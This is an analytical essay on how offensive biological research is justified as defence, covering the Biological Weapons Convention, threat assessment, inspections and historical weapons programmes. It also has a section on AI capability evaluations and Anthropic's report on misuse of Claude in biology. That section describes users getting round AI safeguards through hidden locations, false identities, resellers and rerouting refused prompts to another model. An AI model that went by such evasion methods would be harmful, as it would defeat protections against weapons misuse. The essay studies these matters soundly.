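# Defensive justification of offensive capability research, and the dual-use problem in AI capability evaluations

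## Why defence and attack can need the same research

A team that makes a vaccine and a team that builds a biological weapon may both need to know whether a pathogen can defeat the vaccine. The first wants to improve the vaccine and the second wants to know what to build, but both would run much the same experiment and get the same result. *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker's 2004 essay on American policy, describes a real case. Russian scientists had made a genetically modified strain of the anthrax bacterium in the 1990s, and around 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce it to find out whether the licensed American vaccine still worked. If the vaccine failed, American doctors would learn that they needed a better one. If that result got out, anyone planning to attack vaccinated soldiers would learn that the strain could defeat the vaccine.

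Governments, scientists and AI companies have all defended research on means of attack with roughly the same argument, that the research is warranted because it helps protect people from those attacks. This argument is the *defensive justification*. The same research can also produce *offensive planning material*, which is any research product that would help someone plan or carry out an attack, such as a weapon design, a software tool, a transcript or a ranked list of options.

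Defence and attack can need the same research because the same knowledge, materials or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, a property called *dual use*. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council report from the American science academies, treats this as a dilemma for biology as a whole, since the techniques that produce new medicines could also produce new weapons. The dilemma is central to *biodefence*, the work of detecting, preventing, treating or recovering from a biological attack. Franz, Imperiale and Keim, three scientists who advised the American government on biosecurity, regard biodefence research as clearly necessary and as part of a much larger enterprise that also serves public health and agriculture. That seems right, and it is also why nobody can simply separate the dangerous research from the rest.

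In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark points out that a defender must know how a microbe causes disease, evades the immune system, resists drugs and survives dispersal. Someone developing a novel weapon would have to master the same subjects.

*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes several people inside the programmes who acknowledged this overlap. In 1969, when the United States still had an offensive programme, a Defense Department official was asked what share of its chemical and biological research was offensive. He replied that this was hard to quantify because much of the work contributed equally to both efforts. In 1984 the head of the American Society for Microbiology said of the Army's biodefence projects that researchers working on defence "have to do the same work as on offensive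 matters". The study also finds the same laboratory technique in the Soviet weapons programme, in the later defensive programmes of Russia, Britain and the United States, and in ordinary medical research. It concludes that nobody could tell offensive, defensive and medical work apart by looking at a single research project.

The overlap has limits. The 1969 American policy study that preceded the decision to give up biological weapons predicted that a purely defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would concentrate on mass production and weaponisation. Defensive projects therefore vary widely in how much of an attack they include, and it helps to rank them by that.

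### From treatment to building the threat

Okutani (2007), in *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC*, describes biodefence as an enormous range of activities and calls one of them, threat characterisation, controversial. Threat characterisation, more commonly called *threat assessment*, is research into what an attacker could do, and it sometimes involves making or testing part of the threat. Increased funding made the issue pressing. By Tucker's figures, federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks, and the administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005.

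Surveillance and treatment have the least offensive content and offer little to an attacker. They include disease monitoring, detectors, air filters, decontamination, hospital equipment and the training of emergency crews, along with most vaccines and drugs. Enemark has these activities in mind when he calls most biodefence work purely defensive and clearly benign. The Sunshine Project, a German campaign group, argued that all vaccine work has an offensive side, because an army that used a biological weapon would want to protect its own troops first. That correctly describes one step in an attack, but as an accusation it proves far too much, since by the same reasoning no country could vaccinate its soldiers against anything.

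A more plausible leak from protective work is a file showing which agents the detectors miss or which diseases have no treatment, which an attacker could use to find weaknesses. Tucker favoured two kinds of protection that reduce even this problem and don't require anyone to guess the attack in advance: drugs and vaccines that work against many agents at once, and the industrial capacity to go from an unfamiliar pathogen to a countermeasure in weeks or months.

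Researchers who study known threats grow dangerous pathogens, work out how they cause disease and sometimes alter them to see what changes. The National Research Council quotes two biologists, Nixdorff and Bender, who observed that laboratories routinely make the main kinds of modification that worry weapons analysts, and that much of this work is essential for fighting infectious disease. The research leaves behind live cultures, written results and people with the relevant skills.

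The people involved may matter most. Tucker reports that by June 2004 more than 300 facilities and 11,000 individuals in the United States had permission to work with "select agents", the official term for pathogens and toxins of bioterrorism concern. He thought a trusted insider was more likely than a burglar to be the source of a leak. Documents can spread too. The American government declassified many technical reports from its abandoned weapons programme, sold them cheaply to buyers at home and abroad, and did not try to stop their distribution until 2002. Those reports came from an offensive programme, so they are not evidence against biodefence itself, but they show that documents can remain useful to an attacker long after the research has ended.

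Defenders also test systems by playing the part of an adversary, which is usually called *red-teaming*. In biodefence the term has become very broad. According to Tucker, it covers scenario writing, paper studies and computer models, but also developing and testing novel pathogens in a laboratory, so the public learns very little when an official says that an agency does red-teaming.

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory built computer models of cities and simulated releases of smallpox. The work used no actual pathogen, but it produced information that could help both defenders and attackers. Enemark credits the results with sharpening the debate over whether to vaccinate everyone or only selected groups. However, one of the scientists, James Smith, told the *Washington Post* in 2005 that "we're trying to be the best terrorists we can be", and that in the wrong hands the simulations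 would be a "terrorist recipe".

An *information hazard* is a risk from the spread of true information. An *attention hazard* is an information hazard that comes from pointing people to a danger or an option, even without technical detail. A simulation can create both. An attacker might use the full model as a plan, and even a ranking of attack scenarios with no instructions could save them a long search.

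At the far end, defenders build some or all of the threat, as in the plan to reproduce the Russian anthrax strain and in Project Bacchus. For Bacchus, another Pentagon agency set up a small production plant with commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The plant used a *surrogate*, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous agent, target or task, in this case a relative of the anthrax bacterium. The journalists who revealed the project remarked that with real anthrax the plant could have produced enough for a deadly attack. A surrogate protects the staff and the neighbours, but the plant, the skill of the people who ran it and the evidence that the approach works all remain. Construction provides that evidence in a way simulation does not, because the builders have already found and fixed the mistakes.

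*Biological threat characterization research*, an article in favour of a national programme, argues that a government with a limited budget needs some way to validate and rank threats, preferably with experimental data, before it pays for defences. The argument is serious because a government that prepares for imaginary attacks wastes money it could have spent on defending against real ones. But the accuracy that makes a threat assessment useful for budgeting also makes it useful to an attacker, and removing enough detail to make it useless to a terrorist may also make it useless to a health ministry.

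### Three questions that people run together

Critics and defenders of such work often fail to address each other's arguments because some are asking whether the stated purpose is sincere, others whether the product could help an attacker, and others whether the work is worth its risk.

Debate about defensive justifications tends to focus on whether they are sincere. The biologist George Wald, in *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, called presenting weapons programmes as defensive one of the most frequent ploys for winning public acceptance of them. The suspicion is reasonable, and purpose also matters legally, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 judges a state's agents and toxins by their type, quantity and purpose. But outsiders find it very hard to infer purpose from the work itself.

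Scientists at VECTOR, a Soviet virology institute, engineered a virus that VECTOR's officials said was a step towards a vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat, said the vaccine was a cover story for weapons research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* judges that these contradictory claims cannot by themselves settle whether the work was for a vaccine or a weapon. American army scientists were doing closely related work at the time to develop vaccines.

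Outsiders can also mistake defensive work for offensive work. In 2001 the Sunshine Project accused German army laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because they held a bacterium with added resistance to antibiotics. A Swedish laboratory had supplied the bacterium in that form, and the resistance was a routine research marker. The group later said that one could surely exclude an aggressive intention.

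Even when everyone accepts that research has a sincere purpose, its product may still help an attacker. The best-known example came from pest control rather than biodefence. Australian researchers modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not endanger humans, to try to control wild mice by making them infertile. According to the National Research Council, the new virus unexpectedly killed 60 percent of the mice it infected, even mice of a strain that normally resists the disease. It also killed mice that vaccination had fully protected against the original virus.

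The scientists were trying to solve a pest problem, but their work also answered a question about vaccines that a weapon builder would ask. *The Protective Oversight of Biotechnology* (2019) treats the case as typical and describes dangerous knowledge as an "unavoidable by-product" of open medical and agricultural research. If so, screening scientists for bad motives would miss much of the problem.

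A dangerous product does not settle whether the work is worth its risk, which is a separate judgement. The National Research Council thought the Australians had been right to publish, because the methods were already in the literature, other scientists could have predicted a more virulent virus, and the paper alerted researchers to a way around vaccination so that they could prepare treatments. The Council judged that publication gave a capable attacker little new information and gave defenders a useful warning. A critic who calls the paper a blueprint still has to argue that it helped attackers more, or defenders less, than the Council thought.

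Tucker made the same kind of comparison for threat assessment and reached the opposite conclusion. He granted that American officials might be sincere, but he still thought the risks of making hypothetical pathogens outweighed the benefits. Known terrorist efforts were technically crude, he argued, so the research prepared for attackers who did not yet exist. Defenders were also poor at predicting what an enemy would invent, because they tended to assume the enemy would approach the problem as they would. And the new pathogens could leak or be stolen.

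He also described a harm that arises even if nothing leaks. In a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive steps look threatening to others and lead them to arm. Since governments cannot easily verify each other's intentions, they respond to capabilities, and a laboratory that makes enhanced pathogens is a capability whatever its director intends. Malet (2012) argues that something like this happened after the 1972 convention, when states kept experimenting with the same pathogens in the name of defence, and actors caught in the dilemma intensified the work just as genetic engineering became available. Sincere defensive intentions would not have prevented this, because rivals had no good way to observe them.

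Even some critics of this research accept it in limited cases. Tucker accepted that on rare occasions it might be necessary to test existing drugs or vaccines against an engineered pathogen that another country had already developed, provided that the president authorised it after a review. Enemark allows that experiments against a specific threat might on balance be worth the risk. The anthrax project comes close to this exception, since Russian scientists had already made the strain and published their results. Much therefore depends on whether the threat exists before the defender makes it. Defenders who reproduce an existing threat mostly learn about a danger they already face, while those who create a new one may be the first people to possess it.

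### Where AI models come in

AI developers and governments now run *capability evaluations* that test whether models can help with biological or cyber attacks, to decide what safeguards the models need. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue for testing models before release, while there is still time to add protections. They describe methods including automated question sets, red-teaming, and trials that compare people with and without access to a model. These trials measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. Testers also work on *elicitation*, trying to draw out the most a model can do so that a weak test doesn't lead them to underestimate it. The purpose is defensive, but successful elicitation may give testers the most useful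 help with an attack that the model can provide.

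## Purpose as the legal dividing line, and how outsiders judge it

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a member state to keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This makes the defensive justification a legal argument, because a government with no peaceful purpose for what it holds is in breach of the treaty.

### What Article I bans

Member states undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain agents and equipment. Because the ban covers retention, a government that inherited an old weapons stockpile and simply kept it in storage would also break the treaty.

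The paragraph on agents covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production. It bans them unless a state can justify the types and amounts it holds for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes include vaccination, protective purposes include testing masks and detectors, and other peaceful purposes include medicine, farming and industry. Type and quantity must both fit the purpose, so a laboratory testing a vaccine might need a gram of a dangerous strain but would struggle to justify a tonne.

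This rule is the *general-purpose criterion*. A list of banned agents would be easier to apply. American rules on shipping dangerous microbes used a list in the early 2000s. It covered 36 human pathogens and toxins, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, so a shipper could check whether a sample was on it. But a list fixed in 1972 would have missed anything that genetic engineers made later. It would also have needed an exemption for vaccine makers, which would have depended on their purpose.

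Tucker credits the purpose-based wording with preventing new technology from making the treaty obsolete. But he points out that the text doesn't specify which types and quantities of lethal pathogens a state may keep for threat assessment. An inspector could enforce a list by checking what is in storage, but applying the general-purpose criterion also requires knowing what the owner intends to do with it.

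The paragraph on equipment is stricter. It bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and it makes no exception for peaceful purposes. Enemark thinks it is very important that the text says "designed" rather than "intended", because a design is a feature of the object. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. On this reading, a state may not build a germ bomb even to learn how to defend against one, and a state museum may not display one.

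James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the Convention, gave a similar reason for the stricter wording. He argued that if the treaty had allowed delivery devices for defence, countries could have built all the components of a weapon and called them defensive.

American domestic law is more permissive than the treaty. The statute criminalizing biological weapons exempts both agents and delivery systems held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Enemark suggests that this difference may have persuaded American officials that they could lawfully build and test a Soviet-style bomblet in the late 1990s. His reading of the treaty seems the better one, since the drafters wrote the exemption into one paragraph and left it out of the next. But the treaty set up no court to rule on the question, and the officials who approved the project evidently read it differently.

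The word "research" does not appear in Article I. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* traces the omission. A British draft of July 1969 would have barred states from conducting, assisting or permitting research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons. An earlier British paper had proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation, and to as much public scrutiny as national security and commercial secrecy allowed. American and Soviet diplomats left the word out of the text that states eventually accepted.

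A state may therefore study how a biological weapon would work, but it needs a peaceful justification for any agent it makes or keeps in the process. Diplomats have never agreed on a definition that separates research from development, so a government can describe much of its development as research.

### Research into offence for the sake of defence

American policy had already allowed research of this kind. On 25 November 1969, when President Nixon gave up the country's offensive programme, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, issued National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM-35). It banned the offensive development of biological agents and weapons, ordered the stockpiles destroyed and confined the programme to defensive research and development. It still allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

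The background study that officials prepared for the decision recorded general agreement that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. But the memorandum did not specify which kinds it allowed, and later officials set different limits.

In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, issued guidance on the Convention that permitted "vulnerability studies" and work on masks, filters, detectors and decontamination, but did not expressly authorise creating new pathogens or new ways of weaponising them. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's main biodefence laboratory, went further, telling a Senate committee that the Convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to disseminate. The wording of Article I did not change, but by the mid-2000s, Enemark writes, several American agencies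 were doing or planning research in exactly the areas Huxsoll had listed.

Official public statements sometimes simplified the policy. In January 2002 the Defense Department announced that the government had stopped "all offensive biological research" in November 1969, which is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that expressly allowed some.

In 1984 Richard Falk, a specialist in international law, argued that this arrangement separated offensive from defensive research only by intent, which both invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, a former special projects officer at the Army's biological centre at Fort Detrick, was then administering the Reagan administration's expansion of biodefence. He replied that a better definition of defensive research "would be extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop".

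Dashiell may well have been right that a better definition would be hard to write, but that difficulty does not reduce what a government could get away with under the existing one, which was Falk's complaint.

A stronger answer would be that some activities have no plausible defensive use. A doctoral thesis on the American decisions of 1969 to 1972 lists several that a state could not easily justify as defensive, including filling munitions, building delivery vehicles, testing live agents in the open air and making organisms more pathogenic. Even this list has not held up in practice, because the American government has since maintained that it may develop a single munition to test it for defensive purposes.

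A 1970 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concluded that one could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but that people's judgements depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's programme as a whole. That is circular, because the analyst is supposed to use the research to find out what the programme is for.

### Why declarations and inspections did not settle it

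States can try to reduce mutual suspicion by showing each other what they are doing. In 1986 and 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on their biodefence programmes, past weapons work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. These declarations were politically but not legally binding. According to Issues in Science and Technology, only 70 of the 139 members submitted any between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 took part in every round.

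Even if every government had participated, the declarations would have included only what each chose to disclose. The United States had long presented its declarations as the standard for others, but it left out its secret threat-assessment projects of the late 1990s. According to Tucker, the Bush administration's defense of the omission implied that the declarations covered the Defense Department but not the CIA. He thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had run the same projects in secret.

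Members had meanwhile spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. In April 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text with these elements:

- mandatory declarations of the facilities and activities that a state could most easily divert to weapons
- consultations to clear up questions about a declaration, with the possibility of a visit
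- visits to randomly selected declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate
- short-notice investigations of any suspected site, declared or not, and of alleged attacks

The new Bush administration reviewed the text and found 37 serious problems. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators and so create a false sense of security, would burden drug and biotechnology companies, and could expose biodefence secrets. Other delegations admitted that the text had flaws but thought it struck a reasonable balance between intrusive inspections and the protection of legitimate secrets. The United States withdrew from the negotiations on 25 July 2001, and the other countries quickly decided not to continue without it.

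Tucker reports that the administration feared inspectors might compromise classified threat-assessment research. Outsiders most needed reassurance about this research, but its sensitivity became a reason to refuse the visits that might have reassured them.

The protocol would probably have narrowed the dispute without ending it. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is accurate, and they can ask why a vaccine plant has a building for filling munitions. Governments including Iran, Brazil and Switzerland ran or hosted practice inspections during the 1990s to learn how this would work. But an inspector who finds a small, properly declared stock of a dangerous pathogen in a military laboratory still has to decide whether to believe the explanation for it. The American objection that some violators would escape detection was fair, but it was a weaker argument for having no inspections at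 all, since violators could then escape more easily.

### What outsiders look at

Without inspections, outsiders have to infer a programme's purpose from what they can observe. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed forty differences between a weapons facility and a legitimate one, in funding, staff, buildings, security, technical features, safety and the flow of materials. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes the list as a reasonable way to tell a weapons plant from a commercial drug factory.

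It is harder to tell an offensive laboratory from a defensive one, because a defensive laboratory may also have guards, military staff, dangerous strains and no products to sell. Another American list counts holding pathogens that are not native to the area as a warning sign, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention holds such pathogens too.

Quantities and delivery work deserve the most weight, because Article I refers to both and a large quantity of agent or extensive delivery work is hard to explain innocently. A country that trains troops to use biological weapons has no obvious protective reason for doing so. Small quantities of agent are much harder to interpret. Defenders need some to test their equipment, American laboratories have produced small quantities of anthrax since 1969, and governments have never agreed on how much counts as small. The absence of a large stockpile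 does not prove much either, since newer production technology can reduce the need to keep one.

A secretive government may be hiding a weapon or a weakness in its own defences. The United States usually classifies threat assessments to hide weaknesses. Security rules meant to keep pathogens away from terrorists also reduce transparency. Tucker notes that the controls introduced after September 2001 made American biodefence less transparent just when other countries needed more reassurance.

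Analysts have treated both a lack of publications and open publication as signs of offensive work. One American list of signs of a weapons facility includes few or declining publications. Yet when the State Department accused China in 2005 of keeping parts of an offensive capability, it cited papers that Chinese military scientists had published openly on how microbes behave in air. Enemark sees a double standard, because a new American biodefence centre was planning work on aerosols at the time. If an analyst counts both silence and publication against a country, its publication record can't help show whether its research is defensive.

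Military affiliation and funding are weaker signs, since most NATO members have defensive programmes that nobody treats as suspicious. The absence of a sign can also mislead. Iraq had a weapons programme but no maximum-containment laboratory, although the analyst Raymond Zilinskas suggested in 1986 that checking a country's laboratories of this kind was probably the best single way to confirm that it had no weapons work.

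The American charges against Cuba show that a confident accusation can rest on little evidence. In 2002 Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". The State Department's head of intelligence said that "effort" meant much less than a programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell then said only that Cuba was capable of such research, as was nearly every country in Europe. By 2004 Bolton himself was describing the intelligence as "problematic", although he still called Cuba a threat.

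A private American group visited nine Cuban facilities in October 2002. It saw only five of the eleven institutes Cuba had reported under the Convention, and it did not claim to be inspecting them. Neither the charge nor the visit came close to showing what Cuba was doing.

### A worked illustration

A hypothetical example helps show why weak signs prove so little. Suppose that 5 percent of the programmes an analyst might examine are offensive, and that some sign, such as military funding, is three times as likely in an offensive programme as in a defensive one.

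Suppose 50 of 1,000 programmes are offensive and 950 are defensive. If the sign appears in 60 percent of the offensive programmes and 20 percent of the defensive ones, the analyst will see it in 30 offensive programmes and 190 defensive ones. Of the 220 programmes with the sign, then, about 14 percent are offensive. That is nearly triple the original 5 percent, but a programme with the sign is still much more likely to be defensive.

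Three independent signs of the same strength would raise the figure to about 59 percent. But real signs are rarely independent, because a military institute tends to have military funding, tight security and fewer publications whatever it is working on. An analyst who counts these as separate signs is mostly counting the same fact again. A single sign fifty times as likely in an offensive programme as in a defensive one would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 72 percent. A production line for filling biological munitions might be such a sign.

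The starting figure matters just as much. The same weak sign that moves one analyst from 5 percent to 14 percent will move a colleague who starts at 50 percent to 75 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether the country is probably building weapons. Their disagreement is a numerical example of the circularity of the 1970 study.

### Five biology cases at an AI company

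Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, recently had to make judgements of this kind about its own users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic had better evidence than most outsiders get, because it could read grant applications, research plans and progress reports as the scientists wrote them.

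Two of the cases involved *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. One was a grant application for work on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. In the other, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic accepts that the chikungunya work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, and that the bird flu work could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

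The other three cases had more explicitly benign aims. A state-associated laboratory was applying for a grant to find out which genes help poxviruses resist the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. A state-supported researcher was building a catalogue of venom molecules to find painkillers and antidepressants. Another was redesigning toxins, mostly for medical uses, under a national research programme. Anthropic had reasons for concern here too, since some of the venom molecules cause paralysis and the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

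Anthropic's reasons for acting varied by case. Its classifier, an automated filter for dangerous biology requests, blocked the chikungunya application because of its content. The company investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. The bird flu researcher had used only the company's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

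Press coverage blurred these differences. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reported for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. Anthropic reported about 35 efforts connected with "adversarial state institutions", most of them ordinary civilian science. The headline's "blocked" is also too strong for the poxvirus, venom and toxin cases. Claude drafted the whole poxvirus application in about an hour, and the filter let most of the venom and toxin work through because the company had built it to stop novices from making known weapons.

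Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim to know what any of them intended. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* about the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," as quoted by Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research. Given this uncertainty, the company chose caution because missing a real weapons effort could have severe consequences.

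Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told the newspaper that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, but the published cases do not establish that.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases on the day the findings appeared. Koblentz objected to reading them as evidence of weapons work. He said the pathogens occur naturally and already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Nor did an institute's military affiliation make its research offensive, he said, since the American military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. He concluded that nobody could determine from the published cases "what, if any, relationship this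 research had to a state-run biological weapon program".

Anthropic noted that because chikungunya circulates naturally, people would find it hard to distinguish a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak, which would help an attacker. Koblentz argued that natural circulation also gives many scientists an innocent reason to study the virus, so an analyst can infer very little from it about this particular group. This argument is less helpful for the venom and toxin cases, where the scientists were designing new molecules rather than studying a disease that was already spreading.

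The efforts to get around Anthropic's controls look more suspicious but may have been innocent. Users hid their locations, set up accounts under false identities or went through resellers, and the platform behind the chikungunya request redirected prompts that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thought the users might simply have wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously also thought the users could be legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

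This seems right for the hidden locations, since anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their purpose. Redirecting refused prompts is somewhat stronger evidence, although a scientist whose harmless work kept triggering the filter would want the same feature. The vague descriptions in the toxin reports are harder to explain innocently, but they could also come from someone protecting unpublished results.

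Anthropic also argues that a harmless-looking request should not be too reassuring, because a sophisticated weapons developer would claim a plausible medical purpose. It cites the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason to give a stated purpose little weight. But it would be a mistake to treat a convincing medical purpose as a warning sign, because honest medical researchers have one too.

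Outside readers can easily misjudge a project's purpose even when the evidence is fairly clear. Gounder summarised the poxvirus case as a researcher altering viruses so they could better evade immune defences, but the application Anthropic described proposed removing a gene to make the virus weaker.

Anthropic's decision to act can still be defended, because a company can reasonably refuse a customer at a probability of 14 percent, or even much lower, if the possible harm is a pandemic and a mistake would mainly mean that a scientist has to find help elsewhere. Accusing a state of breaching Article I requires much more evidence. Koblentz said he would want to see the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly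 because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, but without those names other experts cannot make the assessment Koblentz described.

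## State weapons programmes that began as defence or were hidden behind it

Historians know the purpose of a few past weapons programmes because the governments that ran them later opened their files, lost a war or collapsed. Officials had at some point described nearly all of this work as defensive, medical or civilian. They weren't always lying, and their descriptions related to the weapons in four different ways.

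British and American officials feared an enemy's germ weapons and then developed their own (*drift*). The American government then kept such weapons for retaliation and counted them as protection (*deterrence*). The Soviet Union and Japan gave weapons work a civilian or medical label (*concealment*). Iraq first denied having any programme, then called it defensive when inspectors were about to find it (*fallback*).

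### Drift in wartime Britain and America

Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare*, a history based on declassified government papers, traces the British programme from 1930s fears of sabotage on the London Underground to the first anthrax bomb and large outdoor tests. The British set up a biological warfare laboratory in 1940 at Porton Down, a military research site in southern England. A review of Hammond and Carter's *From Biological Warfare to Healthcare* describes the laboratory as being on the margin between offensive and defensive knowledge of pathogens.

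Britain's biological weapons programme continued after the defeat of Germany. *Biological Weapons Testing at Porton Down* places its peak between 1947 and 1955, when scientists ran five series of trials at sea and exposed thousands of animals to live agents. Porton Down was causing public controversy by 1948, but historians did not get access to the policy papers until decades later.

The American programme also started with a question about defence. In the autumn of 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to survey biological warfare because enemies might use it against the country. The academy's committee reported in February 1942 and recommended developing offensive weapons as well. President Roosevelt approved a programme that November. By the end of 1943 the Army had its main laboratories at Camp Detrick in Maryland, a production plant in Indiana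 and test sites in Mississippi and Utah.

The US went from Stimson's question to a weapons programme in about a year, and this could have happened without anyone being insincere. Officials who don't know what an enemy has will want their own scientists to find out what is possible, and that research takes them part of the way to a weapon. Wartime officials also had a use for one, because they expected to retaliate.

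The fear was partly justified. Japan was running a large programme, but Allied investigators later found that Germany had done very little offensive work. In a piece about his book *Living Weapons* in the online magazine Rorotoko, Koblentz says the war ended before the United States had perfected the mass production of anthrax bombs for use against Japan.

The American programme involved some concealment too. The War Research Service, which coordinated the early work, belonged to a civilian department, and its stated purpose was to promote public security and health. Americans learned of the wartime research in January 1946, a little over three years after Roosevelt approved it.

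Countries can also drift back towards defence. According to a review of *Britain and Biological Warfare* in a military health journal, slow approvals and a lack of money delayed the British programme, and officials were ambivalent about offensive work and gradually moved away from it.

### Deterrence in the United States until 1969

After the war, official American policy was to deter enemies from using biological weapons against American forces, and to retaliate if that failed. An official who believed in this policy could sincerely call the weapons defensive, because he didn't plan to use them first. But a country preparing to retaliate needs the same agents, munitions and tests as one preparing to attack first.

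Over 27 years the programme turned seven agents into weapons and stockpiled them. The Army also released bacteria that it considered harmless over the San Francisco Bay Area in 1950 and in the New York subway in 1966, to see how an attack would spread. It treated the San Francisco release as a test of American vulnerability, which it was, but the results would have been just as useful for planning an attack on a foreign city. The public did not learn of that test until the mid-1970s.

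Medical research had the same ambiguity. In Operation Whitecoat, the Army exposed Seventh-day Adventist volunteers to tularaemia, a bacterial disease, and then treated them with antibiotics. Critics have argued that the real aim was to help develop a tularaemia bomb, and that the volunteers did not know this. Whatever the aim, data on how people fall ill would have interested weapon designers as well as doctors.

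The US government did not completely hide its offensive capability. It prosecuted the journalist John W. Powell for sedition after he reported that the United States had used germ weapons in Korea. During the case, a former Army official swore that the Army had been able to wage both offensive and defensive biological warfare between 1949 and 1953. But the public could not tell how large the programme was or how well it worked.

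American biological weapons were a weak deterrent. An official study in November 1969 found that the United States had no missiles ready to deliver them and only eight aircraft spray devices. Secrecy weakened the deterrent further, since a weapon can deter only people who know about it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against the programme, argued that it would eventually harm American security because potential enemies could easily copy it. President Nixon ended the programme that November, although his government kept the right to do some offensive research for defensive purposes.

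Meselson's argument seems right for a country that already had nuclear weapons and so gained little from a second way to retaliate. Counting deterrence as defence would also make nearly any weapon defensive. The Biological Weapons Convention closed off the deterrence argument by making no exception for retaliation.

### Concealment in the Soviet Union and Japan

The Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that produced vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did some of this work, but it also ran a large part of a new weapons programme. *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, by Malet and Rogers, puts its peak staff at 60,000, though that figure probably covers the whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories. The programme also developed long-range missiles to spread disease over cities.

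An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people near a military installation in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson led an investigation that confirmed the leak.

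The decisive evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, dates the breach of the treaty to 1975 and its discovery to 1989–1992, so the Soviet Union had deceived the other members for 14 to 17 years. Clean-up teams later found an extensive stockpile of pathogens in Uzbekistan.

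Western governments knew something about the Soviet programme before the defections. Koblentz says American intelligence had serious problems assessing it throughout the Cold War, but was better than people commonly think.

In 1993 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published a list of signs of a biological weapons programme. They included special training for troops, secret biomedical research, more vaccine production than peacetime requires, and outbreaks of diseases unusual for the region. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that the list would always have fitted the former Soviet programme. During the Cold War, however, outsiders had no way to check for most of these signs.

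Japan had earlier hidden weapons work behind a public-health name. Unit 731, its main biological warfare unit in occupied Manchuria, was officially the Epidemic Prevention and Water Purification Department of the Japanese army there. The unit did purify water, but it also killed thousands of prisoners in experiments under its founder, the army doctor Shiro Ishii. Japanese forces also spread disease among Chinese civilians.

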